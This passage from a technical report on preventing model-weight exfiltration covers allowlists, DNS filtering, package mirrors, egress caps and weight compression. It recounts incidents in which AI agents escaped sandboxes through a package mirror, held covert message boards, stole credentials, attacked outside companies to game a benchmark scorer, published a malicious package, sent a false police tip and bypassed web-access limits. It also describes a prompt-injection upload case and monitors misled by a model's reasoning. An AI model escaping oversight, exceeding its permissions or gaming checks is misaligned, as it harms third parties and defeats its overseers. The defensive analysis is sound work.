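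These rules probably do more to prevent weight theft than any refinement of domain filtering, because they cover the one destination to which nearly every training job must be able to write large files. They apply only to the provider's own services. For a permitted third-party site, the organisation needs either a proxy that can distinguish the organisation's account from other accounts or a similar restriction offered by the site itself.

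### Anthropic's permitted domain

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Cowork, whose allowlist permitted connections to Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. An outside party reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

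Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that permitting a domain permits every function available there. In this case, those functions included uploading files to any customer's account.

The fix resembles the cloud providers' ownership rules but relies on credentials. A new proxy intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects any key an attacker supplies. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, the kind of route Google closed for Gemini.

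Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine, next to the code it is meant to restrict, because a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's by the time it reaches the company's servers. Only the virtual machine has the information needed to tell them apart. This is an exception to the advice about keeping rules away from the job, and code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. A platform that gives each job its own short-lived token could run the same check at a gateway, provided the gateway records which token belongs to which job.

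The engineers also noted that standard components, such as the virtual machine software, had held up across Anthropic's products, while the allowlist proxy the company wrote itself had failed. One company's record is weak evidence, but it is a reason to prefer a widely used firewall to a home-made one when either would do the job.

### Controlling name lookups

Cutting a network off from the internet does not by itself stop data from leaving through DNS. AWS notes that its name servers answer queries about public domains even from a network with no internet connection. A lookup for an outside domain eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, so the query can carry information out.

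An allowlist on the name server is a good defense against data leaking through name lookups. If the server refuses a name before passing the query on, nothing reaches the outside. Queries that a job sends directly to another name server bypass AWS's lookup filter, so the firewall has to block them. Some software encrypts its lookups and sends them as web traffic to an outside server, but default deny blocks that connection unless the server's address is on the egress allowlist.

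AWS also offers lists of known harmful domains and a detector for suspicious query patterns. These are easier to adopt than an allowlist, and AWS suggests starting with lookup filtering as a quick win. However, the lists miss harmful domains that haven't been identified yet, and a slow or unusual leak may not match the detector's patterns. For a cluster that holds valuable data, an allowlist seems worth the extra work, since a training job typically needs to look up only a few domain names.

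That work used to be considerable because many domains redirect to others, and a lookup failed unless the administrator had listed every domain in the chain. AWS's *Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall now supports Domain Redirection* (2024) introduced an option to trust the whole chain automatically. The administrator then relies on the owner of the approved domain to choose sensible redirects. Organisations that filter both lookups and connections must also maintain two lists, and if the lists differ, jobs fail for reasons that are hard to trace. AWS has published a template that updates both lists from a single file.

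### Package mirrors

Training jobs need internet access in large part to download software libraries. In its documentation, Microsoft lists seven domain entries for the most common Python packages and warns that the list is incomplete. Four of the entries are wildcards that cover every subdomain. Some of these sites fail the test of whether an attacker could write to them, because they accept uploads from anyone with an account.

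A package mirror replaces all of those entries with one. The job requests a library from the mirror, which returns a stored copy if it has one. Otherwise, the mirror fetches the library from the public repository and keeps a copy for later jobs. Researchers can still install most of what they want, and the jobs that handle weights have no connection to the outside.

The package mirror is an obvious target because it has the internet access that the jobs lack. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in 2026 through a service of this kind. A cautious design gives the mirror no access to weights or data, accepts only download requests from jobs, and lets the mirror connect only to the few repositories it copies from. The mirror can also fetch approved packages on a schedule instead of on demand, so that nothing a job sends can trigger an outbound request. Researchers who need an unusual library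 then have to wait.

If a public repository distributes a poisoned library, a mirror will probably store and serve it like any other. The benefit is that the library cannot contact its author when it runs inside a job.

An organisation can also reduce the need for internet access by building a container image in one environment and running it in another. Installing libraries requires package sites but not model weights, so the build environment need not hold anything sensitive, and the running environment needs no access to package sites. This is harder on Databricks, which builds model-serving containers under the network policy of the workspace, the area where a team does its work. The build fails if that policy blocks a package site. Each workspace has a single policy, so a site that an administrator opens for the build probably stays open once the model is running. Building in one workspace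 and serving from another might avoid this.

### Exceptions that accumulate

A short allowlist rarely stays short. One of Databricks' deployment tools shows errors under restricted access until an administrator adds six domains, including github.com. On Azure, Microsoft's documentation lists 13 entries for the code editor Visual Studio Code and six for Hugging Face models. With the seven for Python packages, that makes 26 entries before a team requests any for its own project.

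Entries build up on an allowlist because a missing entry stops someone's work and quickly draws a complaint, while an unnecessary one causes no error and can stay for years after its project has ended. Each addition may be reasonable when someone requests it, but a thief needs only one destination that accepts uploads. Microsoft warns customers that it cannot guarantee protection against exfiltration to destinations they add through their own outbound rules.

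NIST's catalogue also has a control for this. As set out by Open Security Architecture, it requires organisations to document each exception, including the need for it and how long that need will last, and to review the exceptions. An expiry date is probably the most useful part, because entries that nobody needs any more then lapse without anyone having to remove them.

Databricks and Google Cloud both have a dry-run mode that can help with the review. It logs the connections a policy would have blocked, without blocking them, so an administrator can find out what a stricter list would break. An administrator who approves everything in these logs will also approve any theft already under way. The logs of blocked connections are also incomplete. On Databricks, some workloads that last less than two minutes may end before their log entries arrive, and blocked attempts to reach certain storage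 in another region do not appear in the main log.

Allowlists are also harder to run at large scale. *Challenges implementing egress controls in a large AWS environment* (2025), a conference talk by a security specialist at the payments company Block, describes running AWS's firewall, lookup filter and endpoint policies on many terabytes of outbound traffic a day. The problems included service limits, ways around the controls, and unexpected behaviour from several AWS products. Databricks caps each policy at 100 permitted domains, which a large organisation could plausibly reach if it used one list for everybody.

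Separate lists for each project, or for each level of data sensitivity, help with both problems. If every team shares one list, an exception for a single project opens a route for every job in the organisation. With separate lists, a team experimenting on public data can have all 26 entries, while a job that loads unreleased weights gets only the four in the table above.

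## How network restrictions failed in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the public internet from compute jobs that the developers believed had no access to it. OpenAI's network rules blocked direct connections, but its agents got out through a package mirror that the rules allowed them to use. In tests that a partner company built for Anthropic, the internet connection was open, and neither company had checked. In both cases, the agents then broke into other organisations' systems.

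### OpenAI's package mirror

OpenAI trains and tests models in containers on a shared research platform. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

Many jobs on the platform had no direct internet access but could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package mirror that OpenAI hosted itself. Any job that could make the mirror fetch something other than a package could reach the internet through it. This is called transitive access, where a job cannot reach a destination itself but can reach a service that can. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless called the test environment "highly isolated" in its first public statement.

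The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried and failed to reach the internet through the mirror | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the mirror | An internal team noticed some of the activity around this time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the mirror | Investigated an alert on 27 June but let the test continue |
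| 4 July | Overloaded the mirror until it failed | Took the mirror offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt mirror | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Compromised Hugging Face's systems | Did not know |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |

The trouble in May began when an agent in a training run was given a faulty task. It had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access, so it tried to get them through the mirror. Four days later, another agent needed a file that was missing from its task and left a note on the mirror asking for it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and by late June they were sharing methods for reaching the internet.

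On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through the mirror.

### The damage at Hugging Face

The agents broke into Hugging Face to try to pass ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices, found that the agents already had a way to generate the answers. They expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their results.

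About 1,200 agents used the mirror as a message board between 8 and 13 July, according to METR, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had intended all of them to work separately.

On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Agents used these and several flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of the company's production machines. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

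The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said the agents used one account to relay traffic and stage files, used another to store data, and only read from the remaining two.

An agent brought one of the stolen files, a 731-megabyte private test dataset, back into OpenAI's environment through the mirror. The mirror thus carried a large file unrelated to software packages a week before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. The transfer does not establish how much the agents could have sent out, because the file travelled inwards and was about 1/2,700 the size of a 2-terabyte model.

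### What the agents reached inside OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 9 July, one agent replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's store with an image it controlled. Any job that then pulled the trusted image could have run the agent's code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any job did. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the mirror used to sign its credentials, which let them create new administrator credentials at any time.

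The most serious access came on 19 July. Agents from a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the mirror that anyone on the network could read, and used it to regain administrator access. Agents also broke out of the mirror's container, took over the machine running it and gained full control of a research cluster. They read 956 passwords, keys and other credentials from a cloud storage service, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created load balancers, which pass incoming internet traffic to internal machines. This may have exposed part of the research platform to outside access.

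Some of this spread depended on ordinary permission mistakes. OpenAI said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that service accounts with too many permissions were one of the weaknesses the agents used, as reported in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI does not list model weights among the assets reached, and it said that the incident did not affect customer data. There is also no sign that the agents looked for weights, which would not have helped them pass the test. The incident was therefore not weight theft, but it shows that jobs with permission only to install packages could gain control of a cluster, a large collection of credentials and a route to the internet. A thief who wanted weights would need much the same things. It remains unclear whether the agents could have stolen weights, and OpenAI's report does not state whether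 any of the 956 secrets could have opened storage that held them.

Most of the evidence on this point comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. METR and Redwood did not examine the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, because it was outside the scope of their investigation.

After the incident, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the model mainly responsible into restricted storage, removed the copies that researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down every job using that family of models, but they later found another checkpoint still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A record of where each checkpoint is stored and used seems worth keeping before an incident, since even the developer can lose track of a running copy during an emergency.

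### Why the restrictions did not hold

Many jobs used the same credential to log in to the mirror. An ordinary user should not have been able to do much harm, but a flaw in the mirror's software let agents exchange this credential for an administrator's. Giving each job its own credential would have made it easier to trace the activity to one job and cut that job off without disrupting the others, although it would not have removed the flaw.

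The mirror also accepted files from jobs, which let agents in separate tests share what they learned. One agent's discovery soon became available to hundreds. METR understood that Artifactory's makers had not designed it to keep users' activity separate, and agents could notice one another's package downloads before they exchanged messages.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs when it rebuilt the mirror in July, and the rebuild erased the messages. The agents then found a part of the mirror that required no login and built a new message board there. The new board was a covert channel, because it used storage that was never intended for messages. Channels like this are hard to prevent by looking for messages, because jobs can communicate through almost anything that one can change and another can read.

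The mirror's own internet access was the most damaging weakness because it made the whole boundary depend on one piece of software, Artifactory, having no serious flaws. Artifactory had several, and JFrog's release of fixes lists eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). Blocking the one flaw that OpenAI knew about on 6 July kept the agents off the internet for less than two days.

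A second permitted service had a similar weakness. Some jobs could browse the web through a cache that OpenAI controlled centrally. On 26 May, agents used this cache, along with exposed credentials, to create a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service. The program then made requests to other websites on the agents' behalf. OpenAI found no connection between this incident and the July attack, but it shows that a permitted site where users can run their own programs can relay traffic almost anywhere, as well as accept uploads.

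OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents earlier. A team saw an agent reach the internet in late May, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that early signals like this should have led to a faster response. The staff who investigated the 27 June alert found that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. When the mirror failed a week later, the people leading the response did not know about the message board. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after finding that agents had gained administrator access.

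OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack late and partly by accident. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI wrote to ask whether its own data was affected. It later asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. On 20 July, it identified its own agents as the likely culprits. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) puts the delay at a week, far longer than a thief with a direct connection would need to copy a large model.

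### Closing indirect routes

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outbound network access for jobs on the research platform. It cut the jobs off from the mirror, which it later removed from the platform, and required every job to run in a small virtual machine. In August it set out a more permanent design.

High-risk jobs, and jobs running code that OpenAI does not trust, must now run behind two separate layers of network rules, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster. An agent that takes over its sandbox, as one did on 9 July, should still be restricted by the cluster's rules. Other controls are meant to stop a job or a compromised service from changing those rules or opening a new connection to the outside, as agents did by creating load balancers.

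Two layers would have made little difference if both had allowed jobs to use the same mirror. OpenAI has therefore also banned transitive internet access for high-risk jobs. These jobs may get web content only from a service that supplies stored copies, and only when a task requires it. Other research jobs need case-by-case approval before that service may fetch live pages for them. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that jobs can reach, so that jobs cannot use them to bypass the boundary.

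This is the most important of the changes, and probably the hardest to complete. A training platform has many shared services, including storage, logging, name lookup and identity systems, and each may connect to others. To rule out indirect routes, an administrator has to know what every permitted service can reach and apply default deny to the services as well as to the jobs. What a service can reach may change whenever someone updates it. OpenAI plans to test for such routes by having its own models attack the boundaries regularly.

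OpenAI is also adding detection of break-ins, exfiltration and unusual traffic volumes on the connections it still permits. Volume detection would be much more likely to catch a theft of model weights than the theft of Hugging Face's credentials, which are only a few lines of text.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The company is building tools that can halt all jobs of a given type at once, and it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

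Many of the new alerts will come from automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. METR and Redwood did not assess the planned remedies, and OpenAI said in August that several were still in progress.

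### Open connections in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, and in four of the runs Claude attacked the same organisation.

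Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, had built the environments. Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions stated that the environment had no internet access, but the machines did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. No network restriction was in place, so the agents did not need to defeat one, as OpenAI's agents had.

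In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which took place in January and brought the total to seven runs.

| Model | How it came to attack a real system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Its intended target stopped working, and it found another organisation's machine | Administrator access, further credentials and one person's details |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional company had the same name as a real company's website | Credentials and several hundred rows of production data; the model also deleted records |
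| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software | 15 systems ran the package, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | It could not reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others | Access to one company's application; the model stopped after concluding that the company was real |

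SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* provides some of the details of the January incident. The model had made its own target unreachable through a mistake in the network settings. It tried eight times to end the task, could not, and began looking for other ways to finish it.

No one at either company noticed this while it was happening, although each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either. At least one of the test environments was open to the internet in January, six months before the review. A single attempt to connect to an outside website before each test would probably have revealed the problem.

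Anthropic's weights were not within reach in these tests because the machines were separate from the company's sensitive internal systems and had no access to them. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the mirror connected the tests to the rest of a research platform.

The review was less complete than it first appeared, because the AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant records missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found that set in August while collecting material for METR, which has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from a much wider range of tests and training. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

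Anthropic's explanation of the models' behaviour also changed. In July it argued that the models had attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to complete a task. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company still thought that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

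### Checking isolation before every run

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now follows a set of rules when it tests unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and asks every outside organisation that tests them to do the same.

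Cybersecurity tests must run without internet access by default. The only outside connection allowed is to the interface the test uses to reach the model, and the keys for that interface must stay outside the test environment. Whoever runs the test must verify this configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assigned targets.

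Verification of this kind would address the failure in Irregular's environments, where the connection was open to anyone who tried it. It might well have missed the problem at OpenAI. A test connection from a job there would have been blocked, as intended, and the environment would have passed, because the route through the mirror appeared only when an agent attacked the mirror.

For this reason, another rule may be more valuable against capable agents. Before a test, the partner should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The partner should also confirm that each task has a solution, since agents at both companies looked for other routes when their tasks could not be completed as intended. Even a successful check covers only the weaknesses the model found in the time it had. OpenAI had also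 tested its sandbox, and its agents later found new flaws.

The rules also require continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. Anthropic's experiments suggest why monitoring reasoning alone is not enough. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents, but a set of monitors that review records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. A record of connections to outside addresses does not depend on the model's explanation in the same way.

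Anthropic made similar changes to its internal systems, and had already set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests into stronger sandboxes. A review of recent internal tests found that models had used incorrect settings in several sandboxes, but none of these cases compromised systems outside the sandbox.

### The October suspension

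Isolation checks do not help when a test gives a model internet access on purpose. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during such a test.

Anthropic found more cases when it extended its review beyond cybersecurity. On 9 October it announced that it was cutting off live internet access for all internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. After receiving an error from a university's public analysis tool, one model found a flaw in the server and used it to run commands there. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, which the police marked as spam. Anthropic did not discover the tip for two months. Several models also used public link-shortening services to get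 around a safety limit that Anthropic had placed on its web-access tools.

Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins and said that, to its knowledge, none involved customer data or its internal systems. They still pose a problem for any policy that lets a model browse but relies on restricting what it does on the sites it visits. A university's analysis tool and a police contact form are both legitimate websites that an allowlist could reasonably include.

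The suspension will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In the company's tests, its new blocking tools stopped all of the reported cases, but it already knew about those cases. In the meantime, it has moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others.

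## Limiting how much data can leave

An allowlist controls where a compute job may send data, but a job can still hide information in permitted traffic. For example, a training job allowed to send out only its progress figures could encode secret data in them. An egress cap limits the damage even when the hidden data goes undetected, because a thief cannot take more over the network than the cap allows.

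### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes an early form of this difficulty, in which a customer gives private data to someone else's program and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Access controls cannot solve this, because the program needs the data to do its work. Leaks are also harder to notice than malfunctions, because they generally leave no evidence such as wrong answers.

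Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can read. Others use outputs the program has to produce. For example, the owner of a paid program must get a copy of the bill, and the amounts on it can carry information. A strict format would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought that reducing it to zero would take more far-reaching measures. Compute platforms have a similar problem. Every job has to return something, if only a log message or a completion notice, so an allowlist can only reduce the leak.

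Lampson also described covert channels. For instance, a program can vary how heavily it uses a machine, and another program on the same machine can detect the change in speed. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

Total isolation would prevent leaks, but a program that cannot call any other program is of little use. Lampson proposed letting a confined program call others only if each is trustworthy or also confined. In 2026, OpenAI's package mirror was neither, because it had serious flaws and its own route to the internet. Closing the covert channels too would require controlling everything an outsider could observe about the program, perhaps by slowing it down. Because this could take a lot of resources, Lampson suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much data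 the channels can carry, as an egress cap does for the network.

### Why weights suit a cap

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that model weights are large enough for upload limits to help protect them. A developer might limit total uploads so tightly that an attacker in full control of the servers running a model could not get the weights out, while customers still received their answers.

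The proposal depends on how much text a model produces over its lifetime compared with the size of its weights, which Greenblatt estimated from the economics of training. A common rule for efficient training uses about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. If a company expected its best model to write vastly more text than that, it would probably do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt concluded that the model's total output would probably exceed the size of its weights by no more than a few factors of ten, and might be much closer.

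A developer could then reduce how much data has to leave. Most of the tokens a model processes come from customers' prompts, which do not need to go back out. The model's intermediate reasoning and discarded drafts can also stay inside. To shrink the answers themselves, the developer can run a weaker model on each side of the boundary to predict what the stronger model will write, and send out only corrections to those predictions.

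Greenblatt imagined a future model of 100 terabytes writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. In a preliminary experiment with small models, Redwood Research got below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the model.

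Greenblatt, who disclaimed expertise in security, gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent any theft that did not involve physically entering the data centre, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. Greenblatt later found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models that do more computing for each answer. An attacker who controls the servers could also use the model without copying it. That would probably do less harm than stealing a copy, because the developer could still cut the attacker off.

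### Anthropic's caps and the SL5 draft

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The controls cap the rate of traffic leaving the environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block unusual flows. Anthropic aimed to lower the caps over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its infrastructure would have great difficulty copying a model before someone noticed.

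Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the caps as experimental, whereas many of the 100 or more other controls introduced at the time followed established practice. It also describes the caps as preparation for possibly moving weights to networks with no outside connection. To set the caps, the company had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which was an early benefit. Any platform would probably have to begin with this work, because choosing a sensible limit requires knowing what normal traffic looks like.

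Anthropic gave no figures, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. The security standard that the caps supported did not aim to stop state attackers, or insiders who could get access to systems that process weights. On a research cluster, those insiders may include many of the people who submit jobs.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets a stricter requirement in its guidance on SC-7(10), the NIST control for preventing exfiltration. Hardware would cap the traffic leaving the isolated zone where the weights are kept, so the limit would hold even if nobody detected the theft and every other defence failed. Greenblatt suggested similar measures, including cables with physically limited data rates and several independent meters to measure their traffic.

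The SL5 limits require outputs to be much smaller than the model. An organisation can help meet them by moving data-heavy systems into the protected zone, removing a model's reasoning from its answers, or sending out summaries. For example, a job that tests a model might store 100 gigabytes of transcripts inside the zone and send out a few-kilobyte table of scores. The draft says the cap should depend on the size of the organisation's model and the attackers it expects, but leaves the specific thresholds open.

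### The arithmetic of a slow theft

A thief with a direct connection needs time equal to the size of the weights divided by the rate at which data can leave. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 million bytes per second, so for a 2-terabyte model:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 125,000,000 bytes per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

At 1 megabyte per second, the same copy takes 23 days. To stretch that to a year, the platform would have to cap outgoing data at about 5.5 gigabytes a day (2 terabytes ÷ 365). If a thief compressed the weights first, which is possible, the cap would have to fall in proportion.

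| Rate at which data leaves | Full model (2 TB) | Shrunk 16-fold (125 GB) | Shrunk 100-fold (20 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 35 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 5.5 gigabytes a day | 1 year | 23 days | 3.6 days |
| 340 megabytes a day | 16 years | 1 year | 59 days |
| 55 megabytes a day | 100 years | 6 years | 1 year |

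Even the tightest of these caps, 55 megabytes a day, lets out about 9 million words at six bytes per word. That is plenty for progress reports and test scores but very little for anything else, since 55 megabytes is about a minute and a half of video at 5 megabits per second.

The cap has to apply to the combined output of everything that can read the weights. If 1,000 jobs were each allowed to send 5.5 gigabytes a day, together they could send out the full model in under nine hours. Limits on individual jobs are still useful for spotting one that behaves oddly. The total also has to include data sent through name lookups, logs and files that jobs save to outside storage, because a thief will use any route that isn't counted.

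### The chance of finishing undetected

Delay protects the weights only if someone notices the theft in the meantime. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* expresses this with two formulas:

time in days (T) = size × fraction remaining after compression ÷ usable outflow per day

chance of success = (1 − p)^T

Usable outflow is the part of permitted traffic in which a thief can hide data, and p is the chance the defender detects the theft on any given day. The second formula multiplies the daily chances of escaping detection.

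If the daily chance of detecting a theft, p, is 1%, a theft that takes 23 days succeeds 79% of the time, while one that takes 365 days succeeds 2.6% of the time. These results are very sensitive to p. The study assumes that p is 0.1%, which raises the success rates to 98% for 23 days and 69% for a year. To keep the chance of success below 5%, a defender would need a p of about 0.8% for a year-long theft, or about 12% if compression shortened the theft to 23 days.

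Nobody has published a measured value of p for a real platform. Detection helps only if it leads someone to stop the theft. Staff at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' internet activity in late May 2026, but the company did not cut off the jobs' network access until 20 July.

A constant p is a simplification, and the study acknowledges that a thief who sends data faster may be easier to detect. If the daily risk rose in proportion to the rate, halving the rate would halve the daily risk but double the number of days, so the thief's overall chance of success would hardly change. A cap reduces that chance only to the extent that each extra day brings some risk that doesn't depend on the rate, such as a routine password change that locks the thief out.

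Even so, delaying a theft has some value. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* points out that a model may no longer be worth much if the theft takes months or years. How much value it loses depends on how quickly better models appear. But a stolen model that is dangerous to misuse remains so after it has lost its commercial value.

The amount of outgoing data usable by a thief can vary far more than the size of the weights. *Aggressive Compression* considers a service with 100 million daily users, where the thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data they receive. The weights take up 3.6 terabytes uncompressed, and the paper assumes the thief can shrink them 32-fold. The times below follow from these assumptions.

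| What each user receives in a day | Full model | Shrunk 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Moving from text to video speeds up the theft more than 38,000-fold, far more than any compression of the weights does. A platform that runs text and video jobs under the same generous cap therefore lets a thief in a text job send out far more data than the job needs. The study suggests keeping the servers that hold a language model separate from those that produce images and sound. The link between them then needs to carry only text, so its cap can be much lower.

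### How far weights can shrink

Developers normally compress a model to save memory while keeping it fast. A thief can accept a copy that works poorly at first, because they can repair it with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested how much smaller a copy could be under these looser conditions.

The best evidence comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers reduced its weights from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and then repaired the model. The repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. On ordinary web text, it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average. The researchers call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. At 0.58 bits per parameter, or about 28-fold compression, the MMLU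 score fell to 48.4%.

The repair used 1 billion tokens, around 0.01% of the text used in the original training. If this alone could teach a model the answers, a thief would have no reason to steal the weights. The researchers checked by giving the same training to a model with random weights. It scored 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve with four options per question, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights.

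A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did considerably worse. At 1.5 bits per parameter it scored 48.5%, compared with 70.5% for the original, and even at 3 bits it reached only 65.5%. The researchers repaired it with 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller model. A longer repair might close much of the gap, but the published scores are not enough to tell.

No capability test supports compression of 100-fold or more. That figure is extrapolated from Meta's Llama-3-70B. Its weights stayed numerically close to the originals when compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter, but the researchers lacked the resources to test whether the compressed model still worked. In a family of smaller models, they found that the larger models' weights lost less accuracy when compressed, which gives the extrapolation some support. But the 7-billion-parameter result is a reason for caution, and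 neither MMLU nor predicting web text measures whether a model can write software or carry out a long task.

How much a model can be compressed also depends on the precision at which it is stored. Moonshot released Kimi K3 at 4 bits per parameter, so going to 1.15 bits is only a 3.5-fold reduction. The study also leaves out the computation a thief would need to run on the compromised servers, which could attract attention. For a model stored at 16 bits, 16-fold compression seems a sensible planning assumption and 100-fold a pessimistic one. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by testing how small a useful copy of its own model can be.

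The researchers also tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this made the compressed copy only 3–10% larger. A more promising method was their watermark, a hidden 128-bit mark that records when and where a particular copy of the weights was in use. It takes about a tenth of a second to compute and survived a short period of further training. A watermark can help a company trace a stolen model but doesn't prevent theft, and the researchers did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

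### Checking that answers are genuine

A defender can also slow theft by reducing the share of traffic that can hide stolen data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to do this for services that answer questions with a language model.

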